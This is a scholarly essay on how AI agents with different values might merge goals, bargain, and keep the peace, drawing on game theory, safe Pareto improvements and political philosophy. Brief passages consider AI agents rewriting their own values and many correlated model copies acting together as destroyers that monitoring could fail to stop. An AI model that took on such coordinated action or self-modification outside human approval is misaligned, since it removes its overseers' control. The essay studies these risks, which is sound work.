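Two agents could also merge their goals. Scott Alexander describes such a merger, or *values handshake*, in *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), an openly speculative essay published on Slate Star Codex on April Fools' Day. In his example, humans have built an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda Galaxy have built one that wants to turn it into thumbtacks. When the two meet, both know that the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning a war. But a war would use up resources, might leave the winner too weak to resist a third party, and could drive the loser to destroy everything. So they both rewrite themselves as a single successor that wants a 60–40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks.

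Alexander sees two advantages in creating a successor with merged values over dividing the universe by treaty. The successor can use each resource for the product it suits best without further trades, and it can present a united front to outsiders.

The difficulty lies in saying what the successor should want. The obvious answer is a weighted sum that counts each paperclip as 0.6 and each thumbtack as 0.4. Suppose there are 100 units of resources, and each makes either one paperclip or one thumbtack. If the successor makes *x* paperclips, it achieves

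0.6*x* + 0.4(100 − *x*) = 40 + 0.2*x*,

which is largest when *x* = 100. It makes only paperclips. The thumbtack AI has exchanged a 40% chance of victory for nothing, so it would rather fight unless war was extremely costly. Different weights don't help. Any weight above one half for paperclips produces only paperclips, any weight below one half produces only thumbtacks, and with equal weights the successor doesn't care how it divides the resources.

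A weighted sum works better if resources differ. Suppose half of the units can make two thumbtacks each instead of one. The successor would use those units for thumbtacks, since 2 × 0.4 is more than 0.6, and would end up with 50 paperclips and 100 thumbtacks. This is the efficiency Alexander has in mind. But the mix depends more on the resources than on the odds of winning, since any weight for paperclips between one half and two thirds would give the same result.

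If the resources are all alike, the agents need another way to get a real mix. They could require the successor to spend 60 units on paperclips and 40 on thumbtacks, but a treaty would achieve almost the same thing. Or they could hold a lottery that gives the successor a 60% chance of wanting only paperclips and a 40% chance of wanting only thumbtacks. Each AI would then expect as much as it could from a war that destroyed nothing, and after the draw no agent with the losing goal would be left to fight.

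The third option is to give the successor diminishing returns, so that each extra paperclip matters less than the one before. If it maximizes

0.6 log *x* + 0.4 log(100 − *x*),

it makes exactly 60 paperclips. With square roots in place of logarithms, it would make about 69. Neither curve matches what the original AIs want, since they value the millionth paperclip or thumbtack as much as the first. They would have to agree on a curve, and each would prefer the one that gave it more. Agents whose own values have diminishing returns can avoid this problem, because a weighted sum of such values often produces a mix by itself.

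### Merging agents that expect different things

Even a well-chosen weighted sum of values can be a poor compromise between agents who disagree about facts. John Harsanyi proved that when the parties have the same beliefs, any policy that cannot be improved for one of them without making another worse off maximizes some fixed weighted sum of their values. Critch and Russell (2017) prove in *Servant of Many Masters* that this is no longer true if their beliefs differ.

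In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the color. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it instead gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy. A robot that gives fixed weights to Alice's and Bob's values cannot follow it, because it divides the cake the same way whatever the color. It gives Bob everything if Alice's weight is below one third, gives Alice everything if her weight is above two thirds, and splits the cake equally in between.

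The robot should instead change the weights as it learns. Critch and Russell show that the robot must multiply each party's weight by the probability that party originally assigned to what the robot has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the weights become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, and Alice gets the whole cake. The robot must also use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party.

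Small differences in foresight could have large effects over time. Suppose H and W merge with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and W's beliefs then give each of ten observations twice the probability that H's do. The ratio of W's weight to H's grows by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which leaves H with about 0.15% of the total. Both agreed to let the weights shift this way because each expected to predict better than the other. Someone who thought red and green equally likely would expect Alice and Bob to get only 15 each from their bet, compared with 20 each from sharing.

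Critch and Russell assume that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree, which Aumann's theorem rules out for agents with a common prior. They also note that the deal helps only if the parties still honor it after one of them has lost the bet. For H and W, perhaps nothing the merged agent sees could show whether wilderness matters. If so, the weights would shift toward whichever parent was better at predicting ordinary events, even if its moral views were worse.

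### Disagreement about what is fair

Agents who see that they would both gain from a bargain can still disagree about which bargain is fair. Suppose H and W are dividing 100 units of land, each worth 1 to H and 0.5 to W on some common scale, and both get nothing unless they agree. If H gets all the land, the outcome is (100, 0), where the first number is H's gain and the second is W's. If W gets it all, the outcome is (0, 50). Every division of the land gives an outcome on the straight line between these points. Three well-known rules each give a different division.

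| Rule | What it looks for | Gain for H | Gain for W | Units of land for H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The largest total gain | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Nash | The largest product of the two gains | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Equal gain | The same gain for both | about 33 | about 33 | about 33 |

If H gains *x*, W gains 50 − *x*/2. The sum of their gains is 50 + *x*/2, which rises until H has everything. The product of their gains is 50*x* − *x*²/2, which is largest at *x* = 50. Their gains are equal when *x* = 50 − *x*/2, so *x* is about 33.

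John Nash proved in 1950 that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions. It wastes nothing, treats the parties alike when their positions are alike, doesn't depend on the units in which each measures its gains, and isn't affected by removing options that would not have been chosen anyway. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule drops the last condition and gives both parties the same fraction of the most that each could gain. On the straight line above, it chooses the same point as Nash's rule. In the trade over ten life-bearing units, Nash's rule gives W all ten, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives W nine and a half.

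The condition about units is especially important for moral disagreements. If H and W decided that W's gains should count twice as much, the equal-gain rule would give H 50 units instead of 33, and every division would be equally good under the utilitarian rule. The Nash rule would still divide the land evenly. Ord doubts that there is any sensible way to combine gains measured by different moral views into a total or an average, and many moral theories don't measure value in numbers. This seems a good reason to prefer the Nash rule.

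But Nash's rule depends on what happens if talks fail. If H expects the equivalent of 50 units from a war and W expects 30, the rule gives H 60 units and W 40, because each side gets half of the 20 units that war would waste. W could object that H's ability to win a war doesn't make H's claim more just. Alexander suggests that strong agents might choose to give weak agents more than the weak agents' power warrants, because the strong would want the same treatment if they were weak. He imagines this could lead them to maximize the total utility of everyone involved. On the straight line above, however, maximizing total utility gives W nothing.

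The timing of a bargain can matter too. Forethought notes that under Nash's rule, many people might settle today for a modest amount, which would give them most of what they want. Once they were very rich, only their unlimited wants would remain unmet, and they would need far more under the same rule to be equally satisfied.

Better moral reasoning might not help H and W agree on a rule, because each rule rests on a defensible principle. If H insisted on the utilitarian rule and W on the equal-gain rule, H would demand all 100 units and W would demand about 67.

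### Improvements that need no agreement about fairness

Agents who can't agree on a fair division might still agree to make their disagreement less harmful. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced *safe Pareto improvements* in 2022. These are changes to how agents bargain that are Pareto improvements no matter how the agents would otherwise have bargained.

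Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate the idea with the game of Chicken. Two players each choose to dare or swerve, and if both dare, they crash. They could compromise by tossing a coin to decide who dares and who swerves, which would give each an average payoff of 3. But if each player expects to dare while the other swerves, each expects a payoff of 5 and refuses the coin toss.

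The players can instead bind themselves in advance to a new game.

| Choices | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the original plus 2.5, so the players' incentives are unchanged. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore assume that the players would make the same choices in both games. Since no outcome is worse for either player and most are better for someone, they can accept the new game without agreeing about how the original would have turned out. However, a player who is certain of winning gains nothing, because a payoff of 5 stays the same.

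The extra value comes from an option that the second player would never normally choose. If it concedes completely, it gets 0 and the first player gets 8. In the new game, the players write "dare" or "swerve" on paper and reveal their choices together. If the first has written "dare" and the second "swerve", the second concedes and the first hands over 3 of its 8, leaving them with 5 and 3. If both have written "dare", they draw lots, and they actually crash with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise. Each then averages −2 instead of −9.

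Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let the players sell an outsider contracts whose value depends on the choices. Under very mild conditions, this makes such improvements possible in nearly every game where the players' interests are not completely opposed. H and W's interests are completely opposed if they are only dividing land that both value equally, but not if they might also fight over it.

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two forms such agreements could take between AI systems. In a *simulated war*, agents bargain as they would anyway, but if they fail to agree, they honor the result of a simulation instead of fighting. H and W could then expect 0.6 and 0.4 of the region's value, instead of 0.5 and 0.3 from a real war. An agent can also give its successor a *surrogate goal*, which the successor cares about slightly more than the original goal. H might build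 a successor that cares slightly more about some worthless tokens than about happy minds. Anyone who wanted to threaten the successor would then target the tokens, and if they carried out the threat, no minds would suffer.

These arrangements work only if agents don't bargain harder when conflict does less damage. When H didn't know whether W would lose 0.1 or 0.4 by going to war, H could expect 0.75 by demanding the whole region, because a W that stood to lose 0.4 would give in. If the agents replace real war with a simulation that does no damage, W has no reason to give in, and H can expect only 0.6 from the same demand, so H would do better to refuse the simulation. But if W can bind itself to accept whatever it would have accepted under the threat of a real war, H can expect 0.8, and W does at least as well as before, whichever loss it faces.

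H would need proof of how W would have behaved in a situation that never arose, as Victoria did with Paul. H might get that proof by inspecting W's program, but DiGiovanni lists the ability to inspect programs among the assumptions that researchers need to relax or understand better. Agents might also insist on different improvements, because some favor one side more than others do, and they would then face the bargaining problem again with less to lose. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024), agents write programs that respond to each other and replace a wasteful outcome with a better one. The paper gives conditions under which each agent would choose to take part and would do at least as well as if it had fully conceded to the other's demands. But the agents must commit at the same time, and they must not expect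 those who opt out to punish those who take part.

Developers could also rule out these agreements by accident. In DiGiovanni's example, a company forbids its AI from changing its own values without human approval. If a war killed everyone who could approve a change, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. He thinks advanced systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements anyway, but he isn't certain enough to leave the matter to them.

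### Bargaining when nobody knows what the other will commit to

Most theories of bargaining assume either that the parties accept some rule of fairness or that they reach a *Nash equilibrium*, in which each party's strategy is a best response to the others'. The second assumption is demanding because each party must correctly predict what the others will do. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) makes neither assumption.

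In the model, two AI agents, Alice and Bob, want the same resource. Each eventually commits to a *program*, a procedure that sets what the agent demands and what it does if talks fail. Once each knows the other's program, they bargain using their programs. If their demands are compatible, they divide the resource. If Alice demands 50% and Bob demands 70%, the talks fail and each follows its program, which could mean fighting or walking away.

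Each player's program can respond to the other's. Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would eventually give in, and otherwise insist on at least half, fighting if necessary. If Bob chose the same program and neither program could prove that the other would give in, they could split the resource evenly. But if Bob had already committed himself to demanding 70%, they would fight.

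Most of the strategy therefore takes place before the programs meet. At any moment, an agent can commit to part of its program, open or close a channel through which it learns of the other's commitments, or spend time preparing. It may want to commit early to a general rule, such as treating both sides alike, and leave the details until it has thought more. It may also want to avoid learning of the other's commitments. Suppose Alice is working on a sophisticated program that she can't yet prove she will follow. Bob might rush to commit to a high demand, hoping she will adapt to it. If she makes herself unable to learn of his commitment, it can't influence her, and he has less reason to make it. This is dangerous because Bob might also make himself unable to learn of her commitments.

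DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the agents can inspect each other's code, that they have accurate beliefs about each other's commitments, or that they follow any particular theory of rational choice. For simplicity, DiGiovanni does assume that all commitments are fully believable, that nobody has private information of the kind Fearon studied, and that the agents have no reputations to protect. The model also leaves out the choices of human developers.

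Because of this flexibility, the model doesn't predict what the agents will do. But if agents must work to reach an equilibrium, what they learn about each other before they commit matters more. DiGiovanni suggests that developers could publish strong norms of impartial bargaining in the documents that specify how their systems should behave, so that others could check them.

### Compromises that an agent should refuse

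So far, the agents have accepted any deal that leads to a better outcome by their own values. The philosopher Avishai Margalit argued in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010) that some compromises are wrong whatever they achieve. He calls a political compromise *rotten* if it establishes or maintains an inhuman regime, one that systematically treats people with cruelty and humiliation. One of his examples is the Munich agreement of 1938. He otherwise favors compromise, and thinks that people may accept a lot of injustice for the sake of peace.

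Suppose a third agent runs a colony of suffering servants and offers 90 units of wilderness to W in return for help keeping the servants from escaping. W cares only about nature, so the deal is excellent by its moral view, and the other agent presumably approves too. Ord acknowledges that this is possible, since a moral trade is guaranteed to be better only by the views of those who make it. But he thinks trade among people of all views is very unlikely to do more harm than good overall, because outsiders will often approve of the results too. This overall benefit would not help the servants, who have no power and nothing to trade.

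Consequentialists will object to an absolute ban because, if W refuses, the servants may remain where they are and W may lose the wilderness as well. Margalit's prohibition doesn't depend on such a calculation, but its defenders can also point out that an agent known never to help maintain cruelty gets fewer offers to do so. The same reputation could do harm if the only alternative to a rotten compromise were a war that killed the servants along with everyone else.

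Ord also replies that moral prohibitions leave ample room for trade. Someone who refuses to lie can make any deal that doesn't require lying, and none of the trades in his examples requires anybody to break such a rule. This reply helps H and W only if their prohibitions are narrow. Margalit's is narrow because it concerns what people do to other people. Neither happy minds nor an empty forest amounts to a regime of cruelty, so his argument gives neither agent a reason to reject an even split. But H might come to see W's wilderness as cruel because animals starve in it. If superhuman reasoners found many more kinds of cruelty than humans recognize, they might also have to refuse many more compromises.

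A prohibition can block a merger even when it allows a treaty. Suppose W believes that it must never destroy wilderness itself but need not prevent others from doing so. It could sign a treaty that leaves H free to develop half the region, but it could not in good conscience become part of a successor that develops the same half. Giving nature more weight in the successor's goal wouldn't remove the objection, because a weighted sum would still let the successor destroy any forest for a large enough gain in happy minds. The two agents could make the prohibition a fixed limit on the successor's actions, but then the successor could not develop any land, and H would do better with the treaty.

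## Models of stability in a world of many moral views

H and W are only two agents with two moral views. A world of powerful AI systems could contain millions of agents and many views, and each additional view could make that world safer or more dangerous. A new agent might be a useful trading partner or a critic who notices a mistake everyone else has made, but it might also be the only agent willing to destroy everything.

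Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* uses several simple models to estimate how much moral diversity would be best. It counts *powerholders*, the people who collectively shape the future after AI has transformed the world, and assumes that any two of them differ about as much as two randomly chosen living humans. It scores each future by the moral view its author would endorse on reflection, and assumes that this view always values twice the resources twice as much, so a peaceful future can score badly.

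### Rare saints, rivals and destroyers

The first model has three types of powerholder. *Bodhisattvas* want to fill as much of the universe as possible with flourishing beings of many kinds. *Rivals* want the same resources for something incompatible, such as keeping space untouched. *Easygoers*, who are far more common, want a good life in the Milky Way and hardly care what happens elsewhere. If the author's moral view is correct, H is roughly a bodhisattva and W is a rival.

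In an auction of space, the easygoers buy the nearby galaxies, and the other two types divide the distant ones, which contain most of the resources. With *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals of equal wealth, the future achieves a fraction *B*/(*B* + *R*) of its possible value. If each powerholder has a chance *p* of being a bodhisattva and *q* of being a rival, the expected fraction is

*p*/(*p* + *q*),

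provided that at least one powerholder belongs to either type.

Adding powerholders does not change this fraction, but it makes the proviso more likely to hold. If a type has frequency *r*, the chance that *N* independently chosen powerholders include at least one of that type is

1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ.

If a type has a frequency of 1 in 10,000, the chance that at least one powerholder is of that type is about 1% with 100 powerholders, 63% with 10,000 and practically 100% with 1,000,000.

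The same formula gives the chance of at least one *destroyer*, someone willing to ruin the future for everybody. A destroyer might set off a physical process that destroys the universe, start a wasteful race to grab space, or threaten to do such things to extort concessions. In Forethought's model, a single destroyer reduces the value of the future to zero.

The next table combines these effects. Bodhisattvas and rivals each have a frequency of 1 in 10,000, as in Forethought's example. The two frequencies for destroyers fall within Forethought's guessed range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million. The last three columns give the expected percentage of the best possible value.

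| Powerholders | Chance of at least one bodhisattva | No destroyers | Destroyers 1 in 1,000,000 | Destroyers 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 43% | 43% | 16% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 50% | 18% | almost 0% |

At first, nearly every new powerholder is harmless, because a future without bodhisattvas has no value to lose. Once a bodhisattva is probably present, new powerholders mostly add risk. Averaging over its guesses, Forethought finds that adding powerholders helps until there are about 10,000, then does harm. It gives this danger less weight than the benefits because it doubts that one actor could destroy so much. Others would probably see the danger and could demand verifiable commitments before letting a suspected destroyer leave the solar system.

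The frequencies are very uncertain. Forethought multiplies rough guesses for three requirements: a strong commitment to doing good, a sound way of reflecting, and the right initial intuitions. The result ranges from 1 person in 4 to 1 in a million. A few bodhisattvas achieve little if rivals are common. With *p* at 1 in 10,000 and *q* at 1 in 10, the bodhisattvas' expected share is about 0.1%.

Forethought acknowledges that moral diversity makes conflict more likely, but its models leave out wars between ordinary powerholders. That risk could grow faster than the risk from destroyers, because *N* agents form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose each pair independently has a 1-in-100-million chance of starting a war that ruins everything. The total risk is then about 0.005% with 100 agents, 39% with 10,000 and practically 100% with a million. Real wars are not independent, and a government could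 prevent many of them at once, so a large and diverse population needs institutions much more than a small one does.

### Goods that many agents value a little

If most agents want unlimited resources for their own purposes, a rare bodhisattva can no longer buy distant galaxies cheaply. Having more powerholders can still help if they pay for what Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* calls *moral public goods*, things that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries. Forethought imagines a million people who each own a galaxy. Each would most like to fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves, but also places some value on civilizations of happy people.

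Let *x* be what one person spends on their private good and *y* the total that everyone spends on the public good. The person's payoff is

*x* + *my*,

where *m* is the value of a unit of the public good compared with a unit of the private one. Someone who contributes alone gives up 1 and gains only *m*. If all *N* people contribute, each gives up 1 and gains *mN*, so the deal is worth making only if *N* is at least 1/*m*. A good that everyone values at a hundredth of their private good needs at least a hundred contributors.

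With only two agents, *m* must be about one half or more. This is why the two utilitarians, A and B, gained from a joint design that each valued at 90% of their own favorite, but not from one that each valued at 40%.

Forethought guesses that *m* lies between one millionth and 1, which implies that adding powerholders helps until there are about a million. It doubts that much smaller values matter, partly because people could hardly distinguish such weak preferences from indifference, and partly because people who value the common good so little could probably find a better deal with a smaller group.

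Its example of such a side deal does not quite work. Ten people, each from a different nation, value copies of themselves at 1, the glory of their own nation at 0.8, and pure bliss at 0.11. If all ten fund bliss, each gets 1.1. Forethought says that with two people from each nation, each pair would prefer to fund national glory. Funding glory would give each person 1.6, but a deal among all twenty to fund bliss would give each 2.2. The pairs would settle for glory only if they could not organize or enforce the larger deal. Since everyone would prefer to let others fund bliss, a larger population helps only if such agreements can be enforced.

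In this model, unlike the first, a moral view has no advantage simply because it is different. A newcomer that places no value on the public good adds nothing to *mN*, however original its view.

### Learning from equals

In the model so far, powerholders don't affect one another's values. Forethought also expects people to reflect better when they face disagreement from others who don't depend on them. A dictator who took power alone might hear only from flatterers, including AI systems built to please. A small group that shares an ideology might do little better. Having 10 to 100 powerholders instead of one would provide most of this benefit, as long as they talk to each other.

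Having more powerholders might help by making it more likely that someone argues for rare moral views. If nearly everyone cares only about conscious experience but would accept some other kind of value once they understood it, someone has to develop the case for it. People without power could do this in principle, but they might lack access to the best AI systems or not be taken seriously. Forethought expects this benefit to stop growing at about 10,000 powerholders, because at least one of them would probably be a "superreflector", a person who orders AI systems to make the best case for every known moral view and to invent millions of new ones.

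Superhuman moral reasoners might all routinely construct their opponents' arguments. A single agent could then consider those arguments without an opponent there to make them. But the agent would also choose when to stop looking for better ones, while a real opponent would have a reason to keep looking.

### From people to copies of a few models

Together, the models suggest that the best number of powerholders is between 10,000 and 1,000,000. Forethought's author thinks the true figure is higher. The models leave out the unfairness of extreme concentrations of power, the illegitimacy of coups, and the tendency of power struggles to put bad people in charge. Diminishing returns to resources in the correct moral view would probably also strengthen the case for diversity. The author warns that the numbers depend heavily on guesses and on what future technology and governments make possible.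 A more robust conclusion is that preventing coups by very small groups matters more than preventing milder concentrations of power, because the first few additions to a tiny ruling group bring benefits with hardly any extra risk.

Forethought also warns that powerholders are usually more alike than random humans, especially when a close-knit group takes power. AI systems could be far more alike than that. Suppose a million agents are exact copies of five AI models, and each model independently has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being a bodhisattva. The first model of stability then counts them as only five agents, so the chance of at least one bodhisattva is about 0.05%, compared with nearly 100% for a million independent agents.

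Copying affects destroyers differently, making it less likely that there are any but raising their number if there are. If destroyers occur at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a million independent agents would almost certainly include some, about 100 on average. If the million agents are instead copies of five models, there is a 99.95% chance that none is a destroyer, and otherwise there are usually 200,000 of them. The average is still 100, but monitoring that could stop 100 scattered destroyers might fail against 200,000 that think alike and act together.

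Copies of one model can have conflicting goals if each works for a different owner and adopts that owner's aims. But they would still share whatever flaws the original model had in its reasoning, so counting the agents or the companies that run them could greatly overstate the number of independent moral judgments.

### The peace that ended the French wars of religion

None of these models explains what keeps agents with different views from fighting once such agents exist. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) distinguished two ways for a divided society to stay at peace. Its members may accept a *modus vivendi*, a truce that suits their present interests, or they may reach an *overlapping consensus*, in which people with opposing religious, philosophical and moral doctrines all endorse the same principles of political justice. For example, a believer might support freedom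 of worship because she thinks God values only sincere faith, while an atheist might support it because he thinks people should run their own lives.

Rawls thought that a modus vivendi depends on luck. If the sides keep the peace only because neither expects to win, a side that becomes stronger may break it. In an overlapping consensus, each side has its own moral reasons to support the settlement. As *Political Stability and the Need for Moral Affirmation* explains, Rawls concluded that this support would survive changes in the distribution of power.

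He traced the modern principle of toleration to Europe's wars of religion. In later work he suggested that people might first accept liberal principles as a truce, then grow used to them, and finally value them for their own sake. *Establishing Toleration* (Dees, 1999) considers a truce that did not develop this way, the Edict of Nantes. The edict, issued in 1598, ended decades of war between France's Catholics and its Calvinists, the Huguenots. It allowed the Huguenots to worship in most places where they were already established, and its secret articles let them keep garrisons in important cities at the king's expense.

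Catholics and Huguenots did not trust each other, but both more or less trusted King Henri IV to punish whoever broke the peace first. After a Catholic assassinated Henri in 1610, the Huguenots came to believe that the government would let Catholics attack them. Dees represents the change by ranking nine possible outcomes for each side, with 1 as the best. The table shows the four outcomes in which each side either keeps the truce or fights, with the Catholics' ranking first.

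| Outcome | 1600 | 1615, as the Huguenots saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the truce | 2, 2 | 5, 1 |
| Only the Catholics fight | 8, 6 | 4, 8 |
| Only the Huguenots fight | 5, 8 | 8, 6 |
| Both fight | 7, 7 | 7, 5 |

In 1600 neither the Catholics nor the Huguenots could gain by breaking the truce. By 1615 the Huguenots thought the Catholics would prefer to fight whatever the Huguenots did. If so, the Huguenots' best response was to fight too, although both sides preferred a mutual truce to war. Many Huguenots joined an aristocratic revolt, which made the Crown more suspicious of them. When Louis XIII marched an army into a largely Protestant principality in 1620, the Huguenots launched a full rebellion and lost. The peace treaties of the 1620s took away their garrisons, and Louis XIV revoked the Edict of Nantes in 1685.

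A stronger guarantee might have prolonged this truce, but Dees argues that it would not have produced real toleration. In 1600 each side hoped to use the truce to win the whole country eventually, and both preferred it to a peace in which both regarded toleration as good. Many thought that giving up the goal of religious unity would abandon others to damnation and endanger their own salvation. Dees therefore thinks toleration required a *conversion*, a change of values caused at least partly by something other than rational reflection. A partial change would have been enough if people came to value peaceful cooperation far more than religious dominance and sought converts only by persuasion.

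H and W would have a modus vivendi if they divided their region according to their chances of winning a war. If H's chance of winning later rose from 0.6 to 0.9, W would be in much the same position as the Huguenots. In an overlapping consensus, H would need a reason within its own moral view not to take more. If H wants only as many happy minds as possible, its only such reason is the damage a war would do. It might have another if it also valued keeping promises, or thought there was a serious chance that W was right about wilderness. Rawls assumed that citizens had some allegiance to democratic ideals after three centuries of democratic thought. AI systems might acquire a similar allegiance from human texts, but a system could be a superhuman moral reasoner without it.

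Artificial agents could also convert more easily than people can. H and W could rewrite themselves to value toleration, and each might be able to verify the other's change. But if they ranked the outcomes as the French did in 1600, both would refuse, since each would prefer a truce that left it free to win later. Developers could instead give agents tolerant values before the agents had any opposing goal to protect.

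Basu (2021), in *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*, re-examines Rawls's assumption that people who reason only from their own interests cannot moderate their demands or cooperate. If that assumption is wrong, a long truce could be more stable than Rawls thought, at least as long as neither side expects a decisive advantage.

### Diversity that keeps a society stable

Rawls saw moral diversity as a permanent condition that a stable society must accommodate. Gerald Gaus went further, arguing in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) that a society searching for justice benefits from many perspectives on what justice is. Thrasher and Vallier build on his work in *Political Stability in the Open Society* (2018) and claim that diversity can also protect a society from collapse under the right rules.

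Thrasher and Vallier first argue that Rawls expected too much agreement. He thought free people would disagree deeply about what makes a life good but could still agree on one conception of justice, or a small family of them. Thrasher and Vallier answer that whatever leads people to disagree about the good should lead them to disagree just as deeply about justice. Even people who shared a theory of justice would disagree about how to put it into practice, because no theory settles the details of institutions. H and W might agree that each should receive an equal share and still argue over whether to measure shares in land, energy or years of use.

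In their *open society*, the only thing everyone must accept is a *limiting principle*, which excludes conceptions of justice that some members find intolerable. It might protect bodily integrity, free speech and freedom of association. People can accept it for different reasons, including convenience. Within its limits, constitutional rules determine how members make and change ordinary laws. The constitution should be *stable*, returning to the same rules after a disturbance, while ordinary laws should only be *robust*, settling again after a disturbance but possibly in a new form.

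A two-player game shows why members may keep a constitution even when they would prefer another. Two officials each choose between rules A and B. If both follow A, the first gets 3 and the second gets 1. If both follow B, the payoffs are reversed, and if they follow different rules, both get nothing. When both follow A, the second official would prefer that both follow B, but would get 0 instead of 1 by switching alone.

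Diversity helps stability in two ways. Separate jurisdictions can test different laws, so that others can copy what succeeds and avoid what fails. For example, Massachusetts tried health care policies that later shaped the national Affordable Care Act. Diversity also keeps failures from spreading. Thrasher and Vallier compare this to farms in Guatemala where people grow many crops together. European settlers thought these plots looked like rubbish heaps, and in many places replaced them with neat rows of one crop. A single new pest could wipe out those rows.

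A different kind of diversity, in how many others must comply before an agent does, could help a rule become established. In the open society, people comply with the limiting principle only if they expect others to. Suppose 100 agents would each obey a rule once at least 50 others did. Nobody would start, so nobody would ever obey. If instead one agent would obey alone, the next once one other did, the next once two others did, and so on up to 99, then all 100 would eventually comply. This result is fragile, because if the agent that needed one other to comply came to need two, compliance would stop after the first agent. Agents with very different moral views also may not differ in how readily they trust others, as the agents in this example do.

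The case for experiments is weaker for H and W than for American states. An experiment teaches both sides something only if they agree on what counts as success. If H develops one unit of land and fills it with happy minds, H will see a success and W a failure, and neither will learn that it was wrong. A destroyed forest may also be impossible to restore. Separate jurisdictions work best when each member cares mainly about what happens in its own, but W objects to what H does wherever H does it. Thrasher and Vallier admit that some citizens will lose from experiments and that nothing ensures every jurisdiction will meet any particular standard of justice. They also cite formal results in which a diverse group of problem solvers outperforms a more able one, but those results require that members see the problem differently, though not too differently.

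### Bystanders who must choose a side

Even if most disputes begin between two agents, the damage depends on how many others join in. DeScioli and Kurzban (2013), in *A solution to the mysteries of morality*, propose that moral judgment evolved to help human bystanders choose the same side. If they are right, a variety of moral codes could be dangerous because it could split bystanders between the two sides, a risk that none of the earlier models includes.

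*The side-taking hypothesis for moral judgment* (DeScioli, 2016) compares three ways bystanders can choose sides in a dispute. They can support the more powerful disputant, which keeps them united but encourages the powerful to exploit everyone else. They can support their own allies, but the two sides then tend to be evenly matched, and a trivial quarrel can grow into a brawl among hundreds of people. Or they can oppose whoever did the more wrongful act. If most of them do this and share the same moral rules, they end up on the same side without always favoring the same individuals.

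Suppose 50 bystanders watch a dispute. If they all oppose the same disputant, no two bystanders are on opposite sides. If 45 oppose one disputant and 5 oppose the other, 45 × 5 = 225 pairs of bystanders are on opposite sides. An even split produces 625 such pairs. DeScioli attributes evenly matched camps to alliances, but two moral codes would also produce them if about half of the bystanders followed each code. Moral conviction could then worsen the conflict by giving people a reason to join fights in which they had no other stake.

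On this theory, whether people share the rules matters more than what the rules say. Bystanders could agree that taking food is wrong, or that refusing to share it is wrong, and either rule would unite them. People would still have reason to argue over which rule to adopt, because the rule determines who wins later disputes. DeScioli cites experiments in which people favored the moral rules that benefited them most.

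Much of the evidence for the theory that moral judgment evolved for choosing sides is evidence against competing theories. One competing view is that people refuse to kill one person to save five because they follow a crude rule of thumb for being kind to others. If so, they should be especially reluctant to kill a brother. Participants in one study instead said they were more willing to kill one brother to save five brothers than to kill one stranger to save five strangers. This counts against the rule-of-thumb view but does not directly show that the side-choosing theory is true. AI systems also have a different history from humans, though those that learned from human texts might have acquired human habits of condemnation.

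Capable agents could foresee the problem and avoid it, since bystanders can unite without sharing a whole moral code. They need one public rule for taking sides, such as opposing whoever first crosses an agreed border by force. H's friends and W's friends could all follow this rule and still disagree about wilderness. A limiting principle like Thrasher and Vallier's could prevent many small disputes from becoming large wars. It would fail when agents disagreed about who crossed the border first, or when enough of them thought the cause mattered more than the rule.

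Whether the same agents oppose each other in every dispute may matter more for stability than how many moral views there are. If they do, each side has reason to arm against the other. Agents who disagree about wilderness but often agree about punishment or property may become allies in a later dispute. A thousand views that combine into two hostile blocs could be more dangerous than ten views that divide the agents differently each time.

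### Rules for agents who never agree

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues propose building AI systems on the assumption that moral disagreement will last. They argue that much work on AI safety relies on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the idea that rational agents in ideal conditions would eventually agree on a single ethics. They cite Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as an example, although Yudkowsky also said what an AI system should do where people's wishes fail to converge.

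Leibo and colleagues think researchers can drop the axiom of moral convergence and still have a workable theory of AI safety, just as mathematicians can replace Euclid's parallel postulate and still have a consistent geometry that is useful on a different surface. This comparison shows that the axiom is optional, but not whether superhuman reasoners would in fact converge. Leibo and colleagues think people should study such questions by observation.

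On this account, diverse societies stay together through conventions, laws and institutions for handling disputes. People may accept a judge's ruling without agreeing with it, because they respect the court, fear the police, benefit from the system or act out of habit. The goal for an AI system is then to behave appropriately in each setting by following the norms of the people affected. For example, a joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant would be out of place in technical support.

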